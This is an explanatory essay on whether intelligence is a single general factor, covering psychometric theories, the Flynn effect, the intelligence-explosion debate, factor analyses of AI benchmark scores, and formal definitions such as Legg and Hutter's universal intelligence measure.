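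These studies are good evidence that vocabulary and reasoning improve each other, but they are observational, so a home or school that was good for both could produce some of the pattern. The studies also cover only these two abilities, so they don't show how much of the correlation among dozens of tests comes from abilities improving each other.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that if mutualism were true, the correlations between abilities should be weaker in young children, whose abilities have had little time to strengthen one another. He argued that g is already stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and a colleague replied that his main premise was wrong.

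### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway return to Thomson's idea of overlapping processes, but they identify the most important ones as the "executive" processes that keep a person's attention on a goal and hold information in mind during a task. Verbal and spatial tests require different skills, but both require attention.

In their theory, strength in one process can't make up for weakness in another. As a simplified example, suppose a person solves a problem only if they stay focused and have the right specific skill. Someone who loses focus half the time can't score above 50% on anything, however good their vocabulary is. Someone who almost never loses focus will do well or badly depending on their specific skills.

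This would explain why scores on different tests correlate less strongly among people who do well overall. Poor attention limits low scorers on every test, while high scorers differ mostly in specific skills. A simple common cause, or Thomson's simple addition of elements, gives no reason to expect this pattern.

Kovacs and Conway would distinguish the executive processes that nearly every test needs from general intelligence, because there are several of these processes, they can vary separately, and no single one has to be involved in every test. The difference could become mostly one of wording if one process turned out to matter far more than the rest. Kovacs and Conway have so far described the processes only in broad terms, which makes their theory harder to test.

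More than one explanation could be right. Van der Maas and colleagues combine mutualism with overlapping tests and allow some abilities, such as working memory, to influence more of the others. Experiments that changed one thing at a time would be more informative than further correlations:

| Explanation | What g would be | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A property of the brain | Changing the property changes all scores, in proportion to their loadings on g |
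| Sampling | A count of separate elements | Training carries over only between tests that share elements |
| Mutualism | A by-product of growth | Training one ability in childhood later speeds up the growth of others |
| Process overlap | An index of several limits | Making tests less demanding on attention weakens the correlations, especially among low scorers |

### Differences between people and changes over time

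All four explanations are about why people differ, not how one person's abilities change. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but no g, because there would be no one else to compare them with.

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports a study in which 101 young adults did the same nine tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The researchers compared how task scores correlated across people with how they correlated across each person's days. The general factor was much less prominent within people than between them, and the pattern of correlations differed from one person to the next. The pattern between people is therefore a poor guide to the pattern within a person. This doesn't rule out a stable common cause, such as the brain's wiring, because something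 that doesn't change from day to day can't make a person's scores rise and fall together.

The same problem appears on a much larger scale in the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, which takes its name from the political scientist James Flynn. Giangrande (2021), in *Genetically informed, multilevel analysis of the Flynn Effect across four decades*, puts the rise at roughly three IQ points per decade. Flynn, in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, breaks it down for American children who took successive versions of one test battery, the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, between 1947 and the early 2000s:

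| Subtest | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Information | 2.2 |
| Arithmetic | 2.3 |
| Vocabulary | 4.4 |
| Comprehension | 11.0 |
| Picture Completion | 11.7 |
| Block Design | 15.9 |
| Object Assembly | 17.4 (partly estimated) |
| Coding | 18.0 |
| Picture Arrangement | 21.5 (partly estimated) |
| Similarities | 23.9 |
| Full-scale IQ | 17.6 |

The Similarities test has questions such as how dawn and dusk are alike, and the Information test covers general knowledge. Both have high loadings on g, so at any one time children who are good at one are usually good at the other. Yet across generations, the average child improved greatly on Similarities and hardly at all on Information.

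Both can be true because calculating a correlation involves subtracting each test's mean. If every child gained 24 points on Similarities and 2 on Information, the correlation between the two tests wouldn't change. A psychologist who found the same g in 1947 and 2002 therefore couldn't tell from it how average scores had changed in between.

Flynn compares this to the decathlon. Good athletes tend to do well in both the 100 metres and the high jump, so the results would produce an athletic g. But if young people became obsessed with sprinting, sprint times could improve for decades while high jump results stayed the same. He thinks the children's scores changed because society's priorities changed. People became more used to classifying things and reasoning about abstractions, but didn't learn many more words or facts.

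The full-scale figure is hard to interpret as a single quantity. If today's children have an average IQ of 100, their grandparents' generation averaged about 82, and almost a fifth of them would have scored 70 or below, low enough to count as intellectually disabled. Flynn considers this absurd. The full-scale gain is also larger than the average gain on the ten subtests, which is 12.8 points. This is because IQ points measure how unusual a total is among people at one time, and being somewhat above average on everything is more unusual than being equally far above average on one test.

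In the same Cato Unbound debate, which begins with *About this Issue*, Gottfredson replied to Flynn that there is no evidence that g itself had risen. If g were a cause and had increased, scores should have risen most on the tests that load most heavily on g, and they didn't. Flynn complained that defenders of g use this reasoning to dismiss the score gains as hollow, so that no evidence could count against g.

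Both could be right about the data. Perhaps g causes much of the difference between children of the same generation, and something else caused the change between generations. If so, full-scale IQ rose by more than a standard deviation without any rise in g. Even if a total score measures a common cause well among people tested at the same time, it may not measure changes in that cause over time.

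Mutualism can accommodate uneven gains fairly easily. In the five-ability example, a change in society that raised the limit of one ability would raise that ability a lot and the others only slightly.

### The dispute about an intelligence explosion

The same problem comes up in arguments about the future of AI. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better systems, which then build even better ones. Critics often object that this idea treats intelligence as a single substance that a machine could keep acquiring.

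The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this objection in 2014, in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought that a single AI project might quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He thinks that brains and software both get this ability from a large number of separate modules. Because most tasks use many modules, people would have a g factor even if the modules varied independently, which is essentially Thomson's argument.

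Hanson concludes that there is no single place to improve intelligence. A machine that was better at almost everything would need better versions of thousands of modules, and a small project couldn't produce that many improvements faster than everybody else combined. He accepts that smarter machines might greatly speed up world economic growth. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he says the feared scenario requires a new method of self-improvement that "works across a very wide range of tasks".

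In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to critics who think an intelligence explosion requires some essence of intelligence. He compares intelligence to strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, which means he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and so on. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since each might win at different things. The word "strength" is still useful because different kinds of strength are correlated.

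Alexander argues that intelligence works the same way. Scores on the verbal and mathematics sections of the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands. He also argues that many abilities improve together when a brain has more neurons, or when an artificial neural network is larger and has more training data. GPT-4, for example, did better than GPT-2 on both sections of the SAT. If a neural network became better than people at designing chips, it could help build even larger networks. Alexander says this makes an intelligence explosion a coherent idea but doesn't show that one will happen.

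According to one published reply to Alexander, intelligence is a useful concept for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, but not for comparing AI systems in general. Its example is a "football quotient" with a written and a physical part. Scores on the two parts would probably correlate among people, because those who play football also learn the rules. GPT-4 might do brilliantly on the written part but be unable to take the physical one, while a trained monkey would do well only on the physical part. People have similar brains, with vision, memory and language, but AI systems can have completely different designs. There is no good answer to whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car. The reply adds that the two SAT sections are a weak test of generality because both rely on reading.

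Some of the reply's examples are out of date. It cited GPT-4's poor vision and lack of long-term memory, and many later models handle both text and images. But its main point still holds for comparisons between systems with very different designs. Even MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from an institute known for warning about an intelligence explosion, doubts that AI systems will have a number as informative as g. It says that any overall score for the chess computer Deep Blue or for Google Maps would hide important strengths and weaknesses. So people can believe in an intelligence explosion without believing in a g factor for machines.

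The existence of many modules does not establish Hanson's claim that nobody could improve them together. Suppose that, in Thomson's example, a drug gave everybody a random tenth of the elements they lacked. Scores would rise on every test, although the elements would remain independent. Training a larger neural network on more data seems to have a similar effect, since it improves performance on many tasks that nobody worked on separately. Hanson expected software to take centuries to rival human abilities, but progress since 2014 makes that estimate look far too long.

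His doubts about a single project overtaking the world have held up better. A general method helps one project pull ahead only if its rivals can't use it too. The lead on Epoch's index has changed hands often, which suggests that rivals have caught up quickly.

Alexander's SAT figure only weakly supports his conclusion because it describes differences between people at one time. The Flynn effect shows that abilities can correlate in this way and still improve separately. His comparison of successive GPT models is more relevant because it concerns improvement over time. But developers changed the models' size, training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

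An intelligence explosion wouldn't require all abilities to improve together. A system that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else could still build a better successor. Whether growth runs away depends mostly on how much each improvement helps with the next, as the mutualism equation illustrates. If two abilities each have a limit of 10 on their own and help each other with a strength of 0.2, they level off at 12.5. They level off at 20 with a strength of 0.5 and at 100 with a strength of 0.9. At a strength of 1 or more, they never level off. Alexander is right that runaway growth is possible without any single essence of intelligence, but we can't tell from the correlations between test scores whether the feedback in AI research is strong enough to produce it.

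## What the correlations between AI benchmarks show

Researchers look for a general factor in AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then doing the same calculations that psychologists do for people. The correlations are mostly positive, and the first dimension usually accounts for more of the variance than it does in people. But AI models differ in ways that people don't. Some came out years after others, some are a thousand times larger, and companies build them with the benchmarks in mind. Each of these differences can make scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, so a large general factor is harder to interpret in AI models than in people.

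### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. The models had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network whose count is the usual measure of its size. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

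Using a method that balances fit against simplicity, Burnell and colleagues settled on three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension (such as summarising news articles), language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning (such as solving maths problems), and concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". The three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum, which the researchers had expected with so few language models. A second method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way.

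According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), two studies from 2024 found a more dominant first dimension. In one, Ruan and colleagues analysed the scores of 77 models on 7 benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the first three for 96.7%. They kept three components because using three gave the best predictions of how models would do on other, more complex tasks.

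Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and removed those that were too similar, leaving 591. They tried to sort 12 benchmarks into broad abilities taken from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor, on which every benchmark loaded, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that Ilić and Gignac thought this factor was closer to achievement, or acquired knowledge, than to intelligence.

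More recent analyses have mostly found a single factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used Artificial Analysis's scores for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than would be expected from random data with the same number of models and benchmarks. Only one factor met this criterion. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity in six domains, also found one factor, which accounted for 81.5% of the variance among 83 models.

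These results differ from those of Burnell and colleagues mostly in how the researchers described the correlations. If 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, an equally weighted total accounts for (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27, or 58%, of the variance, and the first principal component must account for at least as much. Burnell and colleagues rotated their three factors, which divided this common variance among them, but the factors were still correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. Spearman and Thurstone had the same disagreement about people, and in both cases one set of scores supports both descriptions.

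Epoch AI tested whether different kinds of benchmarks rank models in the same order. It calculated rank correlations, which ignore the size of the gaps between models, for 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a different kind of benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another of the same kind.

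The correlations between AI benchmarks support the claim that performance on different tasks moves together. Epoch AI describes them as evidence of a common factor "driving AI capabilities", but they don't support this stronger causal claim, since Thomson's independent elements or mutualism could also produce them.

### What raises the correlations

Release date alone can create a general factor. Suppose three models from 2023 score 10, 20 and 30 on a mathematics test and 30, 20 and 10 on an image test. Three models from 2025 have the same pattern, with every score 50 points higher. Within each year, the correlation between the tests is −1, because the models that are better at mathematics are worse with images. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.81, and the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance.

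Krakauer also found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in real data. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (writing code) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, and the second component accounted for only 7% of the variance.

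Newer models mostly score higher on this component. On a scale from 0 for the weakest model in the set to 100 for the strongest, Llama 2 (July 2023) scores 0, GPT-4 58, GPT-4o 86 and OpenAI's o1-preview 100.

To remove the effect of date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Date alone accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. In the invented example, this correction would restore the correlation of −1. In Krakauer's data, all ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. So models that score above the trend for their date on one benchmark usually do so on the others.

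Model size could still explain that. Developers often release small models alongside large ones, and Krakauer's data include several such sets. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling.

Kearns examined the effect of size in a much larger sample, using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. This is a set of puzzles and language problems on which no model had beaten the average human rater when researchers compiled it. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's size, using an S-shaped curve, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative.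 Calculated from the eigenvalues, the largest dimension's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%.

It isn't obvious that the effect of size should count as inflation. Kearns objects that a factor which mostly tracks size is a poor measure of capability, since anyone can look up how large an open model is. But if making a network larger improves its performance on nearly everything, size is a good candidate for the common cause that the factor is supposed to reflect. Whether to subtract the effect of size depends on what the factor is used for. A forecaster who expects models to keep growing wants to include it, while a buyer choosing between two models of equal size needs a measure that excludes it.

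After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models with this further training tended to do better on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50). These models differed from the others in other ways too, so the correlations don't prove that the training caused either difference, but they do suggest that it can help one ability and harm another.

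Shared training data could also contribute to the correlations. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has learned more of this text will tend to know more law, more chemistry and more programming, even if its knowledge of each subject is separate from the rest. This would be a version of Thomson's model, with facts and procedures as the elements.

Developers also aim at the same tests. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 listed its results on nineteen benchmarks, and a company that expects to publish such a table has a reason to improve on all of them. Only well-funded companies can afford to do that, so scores would rise together across models even if each improvement needed separate work. Companies may also hold back models that do badly in internal tests, and some models' training data has included test questions. Krakauer lists shared data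 and shared targets as possible causes but doesn't estimate the effect of either. He also corrected only for date, and Kearns only for size, so each corrected figure probably still includes some of the effect that the other removed.

### Among models of similar date

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately. For this he used four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

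| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He interprets this as a rise and fall. In the second period, companies were all building larger networks and training them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Then they began to specialise. The last period includes "reasoning" models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. He says these models stand out more on hard mathematics and science than on general knowledge or simple arithmetic, which creates a second dimension.

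The story is plausible, but the 64% is very weak evidence for it. Krakauer says he can't test the result statistically with only four models. For the previous period, which had seven models, he shuffled the scores many times so that any correlation between the benchmarks was accidental, and about one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more. With four models, chance will produce such a figure more often. The last row is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none at all.

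The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but it has other possible explanations. The second period lasted thirteen months and the third about six, so differences in release date could have raised the correlations more in the second. The models also got closer to the maximum score between the two periods, with their average on the five core benchmarks rising from 59% to 80%. When most models do well on a test, the remaining differences are small and depend more on chance. This lowers correlations, as testing only university students did for Guilford.

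Krakauer also claims that the general factor conceals trade-offs, such as models gaining knowledge at the expense of coding. After he subtracted the first component from the scores of all 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24.

But the subtraction itself makes the average negative. The leftover scores measure each model against its own general level, so a model that is above that level on some tests must be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests whose leftover scores vary equally, the average correlation must be −0.25, which is almost exactly what he found. The subtraction doesn't determine which pairs stay positive, so those pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond remained correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. There may therefore be one smaller dimension for hard problems and another for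 routine ones, as in Carroll's hierarchy for people.

As further evidence of change, Krakauer says the general factor "rotates". When he added DeepSeek V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the direction defined by the five weights turned by 6.4 degrees. The weights stayed nearly the same in this change, which he calls "The Great Rotation". Their similarity before and after was 0.994, where 1 means identical. Removing GPT-4 alone turns them by more than 3 degrees.

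His data show that the general factor isn't only an effect of release date. In both the second and third periods, the general factor is larger than chance would produce, while no second factor is larger than chance would produce. His data are inconclusive for models released since late 2024. Epoch AI thinks some models might rank differently on Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024, than on other benchmarks.

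### How many dimensions there are

The studies so far differ in the share of variance they give to the largest dimension, and the differences follow a pattern:

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest dimension | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% | 1 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% | 3 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
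| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 2 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | about 62% | 5 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | at least 58% | 3 |

The first component accounted for a smaller share of the variance in studies that used more tests. This is partly arithmetic, because each test makes up a larger part of a short list. But arithmetic alone doesn't explain the difference, because if five tests correlated at 0.56, as Burnell and colleagues' tasks did on average, the first component would account for only 65%, not 90%. Longer lists probably also contain more varied tasks. The pattern could be partly coincidence, since there are only seven studies and they used different methods and models, but it is a good reason not to quote the 90% on its own.

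The largest dimension in Epoch AI's analysis of the data behind its index fits the same pattern. Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of operating a computer and understanding video, and found that the first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar. A second component was on the borderline of what random data might produce, and the rest looked like noise. (Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled each gap from the five most similar entries, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.)

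The second component gave positive weights to The Agent Company, OSWorld and other tests in which a model carries out a long task using software. It gave negative weights to two visual tests and to FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch's analyst couldn't interpret this pattern until a colleague recognised it as Claude's. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five that scored lowest all came from OpenAI.

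Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model plans and carries out programming work by itself. Its models became very good at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the "contingent" world of separate abilities, because in the "deep" world the investment in coding should have improved the mathematics too. Epoch suggests testing this by checking whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual rise with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them.

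*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most dimensions. It tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, which it labelled "skills", including understanding long documents, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks of the same type sometimes fell under different skills. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both sets of factual questions, but they loaded most strongly on different factors, probably because GPQA requires scientific reasoning and TriviaQA requires finding evidence in a text.

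Maimon and colleagues found eight skills partly because of the rules they chose. They kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1 and aimed to account for 85% of the variance. The eigenvalue rule tends to keep too many factors when the sample is small. In Krakauer's data on six benchmarks, for example, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the rule would have kept that factor, but shuffled scores often gave an eigenvalue just as large. Maimon and colleagues also required the skills to be uncorrelated, so their method had to spread any general ability across the eight. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

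The paper's better evidence against relying on one score is a pair of models with almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The models were rated 1322 and 1316 but had clearly different strengths across the eight skills. Such differences can exist however many factors a study keeps. Even if one dimension accounts for three quarters of the variance across all models, two models at the same point on it can differ only in the remaining quarter, so that quarter is what matters when choosing between them.

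### People and AI models on the same scale

Studies that compare AI models only with one another can't show whether the same tasks are difficult for AI models and people. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and close to chance on GPQA's science questions. Many AI models do better on GPQA than on ARC-AGI. A single scale gives each benchmark one level of difficulty, so it can't represent ARC-AGI as easier than GPQA for people but harder for models.

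A Bayesian version of the ECI from August 2026 is meant to solve this by giving every test-taker four abilities instead of one. The test-takers are AI models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The Bayesian calculation combines the data with stated assumptions and returns a range of plausible values for each ability. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and four loadings, which determine how much each ability counts towards the score. A test-taker's strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

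The developers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- Fluid Intelligence covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning covers GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of specialist chemistry and biology.
- Agentic Capabilities covers long tasks such as software projects.
- Legacy QA covers older question-answering tests that models had largely mastered by 2024.

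People and models come out in a different order on each axis. On scientific knowledge, the best models are ahead of every human group. The best model scored 95% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 81% for experts in the relevant field and 22% for capable people outside it, who would have got 25% by guessing. On agentic tasks, the best models had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles they were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts. (The apparent human lead on the older tests means little, because nobody had run the newest models on them.)

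The four-axis version predicted held-back scores much better than a one-axis version did. This is good evidence that one axis is too few for people and models together, but weak evidence for these particular four. The test-takers had results on only 6% of the possible tests, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes until the developers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still behind the average person on abstract puzzles.

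Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch with three tests that psychologists use to study specific mental abilities. The first uses Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. The second involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. The third involves sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The researchers gave the tests to ten AI models from 2025 and to small groups of people, and compared which versions were hardest for the models and for the people.

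People agreed closely with one another (median correlation 0.79). Only GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) matched the human pattern, while the other eight models had correlations with people that were close to zero or negative. Models usually did better on tests presented in words than in pictures, but people found the matrix puzzles much easier as pictures, getting about 81% correct compared with 44% as text. In the search for tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, whereas the models made mistakes even though they had a full record of their moves.

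Despite this, a model's overall result on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks. A general factor can therefore exist among AI models even if the tasks that are hard for most of them differ from those that are hard for people. The factor ranks models against one another, but a model that matches experts on one benchmark may still do worse than ordinary people on another.

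The picture version of the matrix puzzles was an exception, correlating only 0.09 with the standard average. Epoch's proposed test was meant to find this kind of result, an ability that doesn't rise with general capability. The figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten models, and the puzzles may mostly have measured visual perception.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

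Psychologists call how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure its construct validity. Kearns applies two of the standard requirements for construct validity to AI benchmarks. Scores on two tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other, which is called convergent validity. They should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If a mathematics benchmark correlates just as strongly with a geography quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, there is no evidence that it measures anything more specific than how good a model is overall.

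By this standard, Epoch's benchmarks do well on the first requirement and only slightly meet the second, with median correlations of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. The correlations between tasks in Kearns's data vary more. Two tasks that involve recalling details from lists correlate at 0.93, while judging statements about sport correlates at only 0.11 with working out who is lying.

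The creativity benchmark raises the same problem. *AGC-Bench* tested whether its creativity factor was just general capability by removing the part that a measure of fluid reasoning could predict. The factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance, down from 81.5%, so it is probably not just fluid reasoning. But controlling for one measure of reasoning doesn't control for everything that better models have in common, such as size and training data, so the factor may still reflect general capability more than creativity.

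Kearns hoped to identify more specific abilities by including model size in the factor analysis. In an ordinary analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the 19 tasks. With size included, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size.

The thesis also contains a comparison that counts against this conclusion. In the new version, Kearns both added size and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they flatten out near the top and bottom of a benchmark. Rescaling alone, without size, gave almost the same result, with three factors at 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling therefore broke up the dominant factor, so in this data set, how dominant the general factor looks depends on the scale of the scores. These factors can also correlate with one another, so general ability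 may still be present in what they share.

A better test of the factors is whether they help to predict performance. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other eighteen, and used the weaker 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on the missing task. Predicting from size alone gave an average squared error of 3.56. Five principal components reduced it to 1.47 and Kearns's factors to 1.16, though the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Both methods predicted better than size alone on all 19 tasks. Kearns examined the components individually for one task, recognising geometric shapes, and only the first was clearly related to the scores on that task.

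## Choosing which tasks count and how much

Anyone who builds a composite score has to choose which tasks to include, how much to weight each one, and how to combine the results. Factor analysis can supply weights, but only after somebody has chosen the tests. Economists who calculate GDP can use market prices as weights, but benchmarks have no obvious equivalent. Some researchers have tried to avoid these choices by defining intelligence so precisely that the tasks, the weights, and the method of combining them follow from the definition.

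### A definition that covers every task

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is whatever is taking the test, and an environment is anything it can interact with. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. A more intelligent player would also notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

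The score adds up the agent's performance in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string almost never has a short program.
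- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

This task list leaves nothing out, but an infinite number of environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

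The definition gives sensible results for simple cases. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that remembers which actions earned rewards and usually repeats them scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward under the same weights.

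No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

A deeper problem is that program length depends on the computer that runs the program, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They point out that changing the machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment is. A few extra bits matter little when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but the weights are powers of two, so ten extra bits make an environment count about a thousand times less.

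In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. In one example environment, one first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and another leads to "hell", with no reward forever. They proved that some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent's score would then be above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. If AIXI, built for a different machine, chose hell, it would be rated almost completely unintelligent. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it close to the highest possible score. Hutter, who helped invent the score, therefore now calls it "entirely subjective".

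Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. Requiring that programs for some standard machine need only a few extra bits to run on the chosen one doesn't help much, because somebody still has to choose the standard machine. The rigged machine is also close to the standard one by this measure, since cutting the weight of all other environments to 0.1% is like adding only about ten bits to each of their programs.

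*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights for a different reason. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Occam's razor is at best advice about what to believe, and does not by itself imply that success in simple environments should count for more. Somebody who wants to know whether an AI system can run a hospital may care most about the complicated environments that this formula gives almost no weight.

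### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than skill itself. Suppose two systems become equally good at a new card game, one after a hundred games and the other after a million. A test of skill gives them the same score, but Chollet would say the first is more intelligent, provided it didn't start with more relevant knowledge.

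Defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new tasks, given what it already knows, explains why Deep Blue seems unintelligent without our having to count its failures at everything else. But this definition still needs a task list, because a system might learn card games efficiently and languages inefficiently. It also needs a way to measure prior knowledge, which is difficult for a language model that may have read about thousands of card games.

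In March 2026, in posts quoted by the blog Noahpinion, Chollet added that intelligence has a ceiling and should not be treated as an unlimited quantity like height: "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvements make little difference. He thinks smart people are not yet at the limit. He also thinks machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, though people can get many of these from tools.

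If he is right, talk of an AI system with an IQ of 10,000 makes no sense. Particular tasks may have ceilings too. Noahpinion cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because so much depends on chance.

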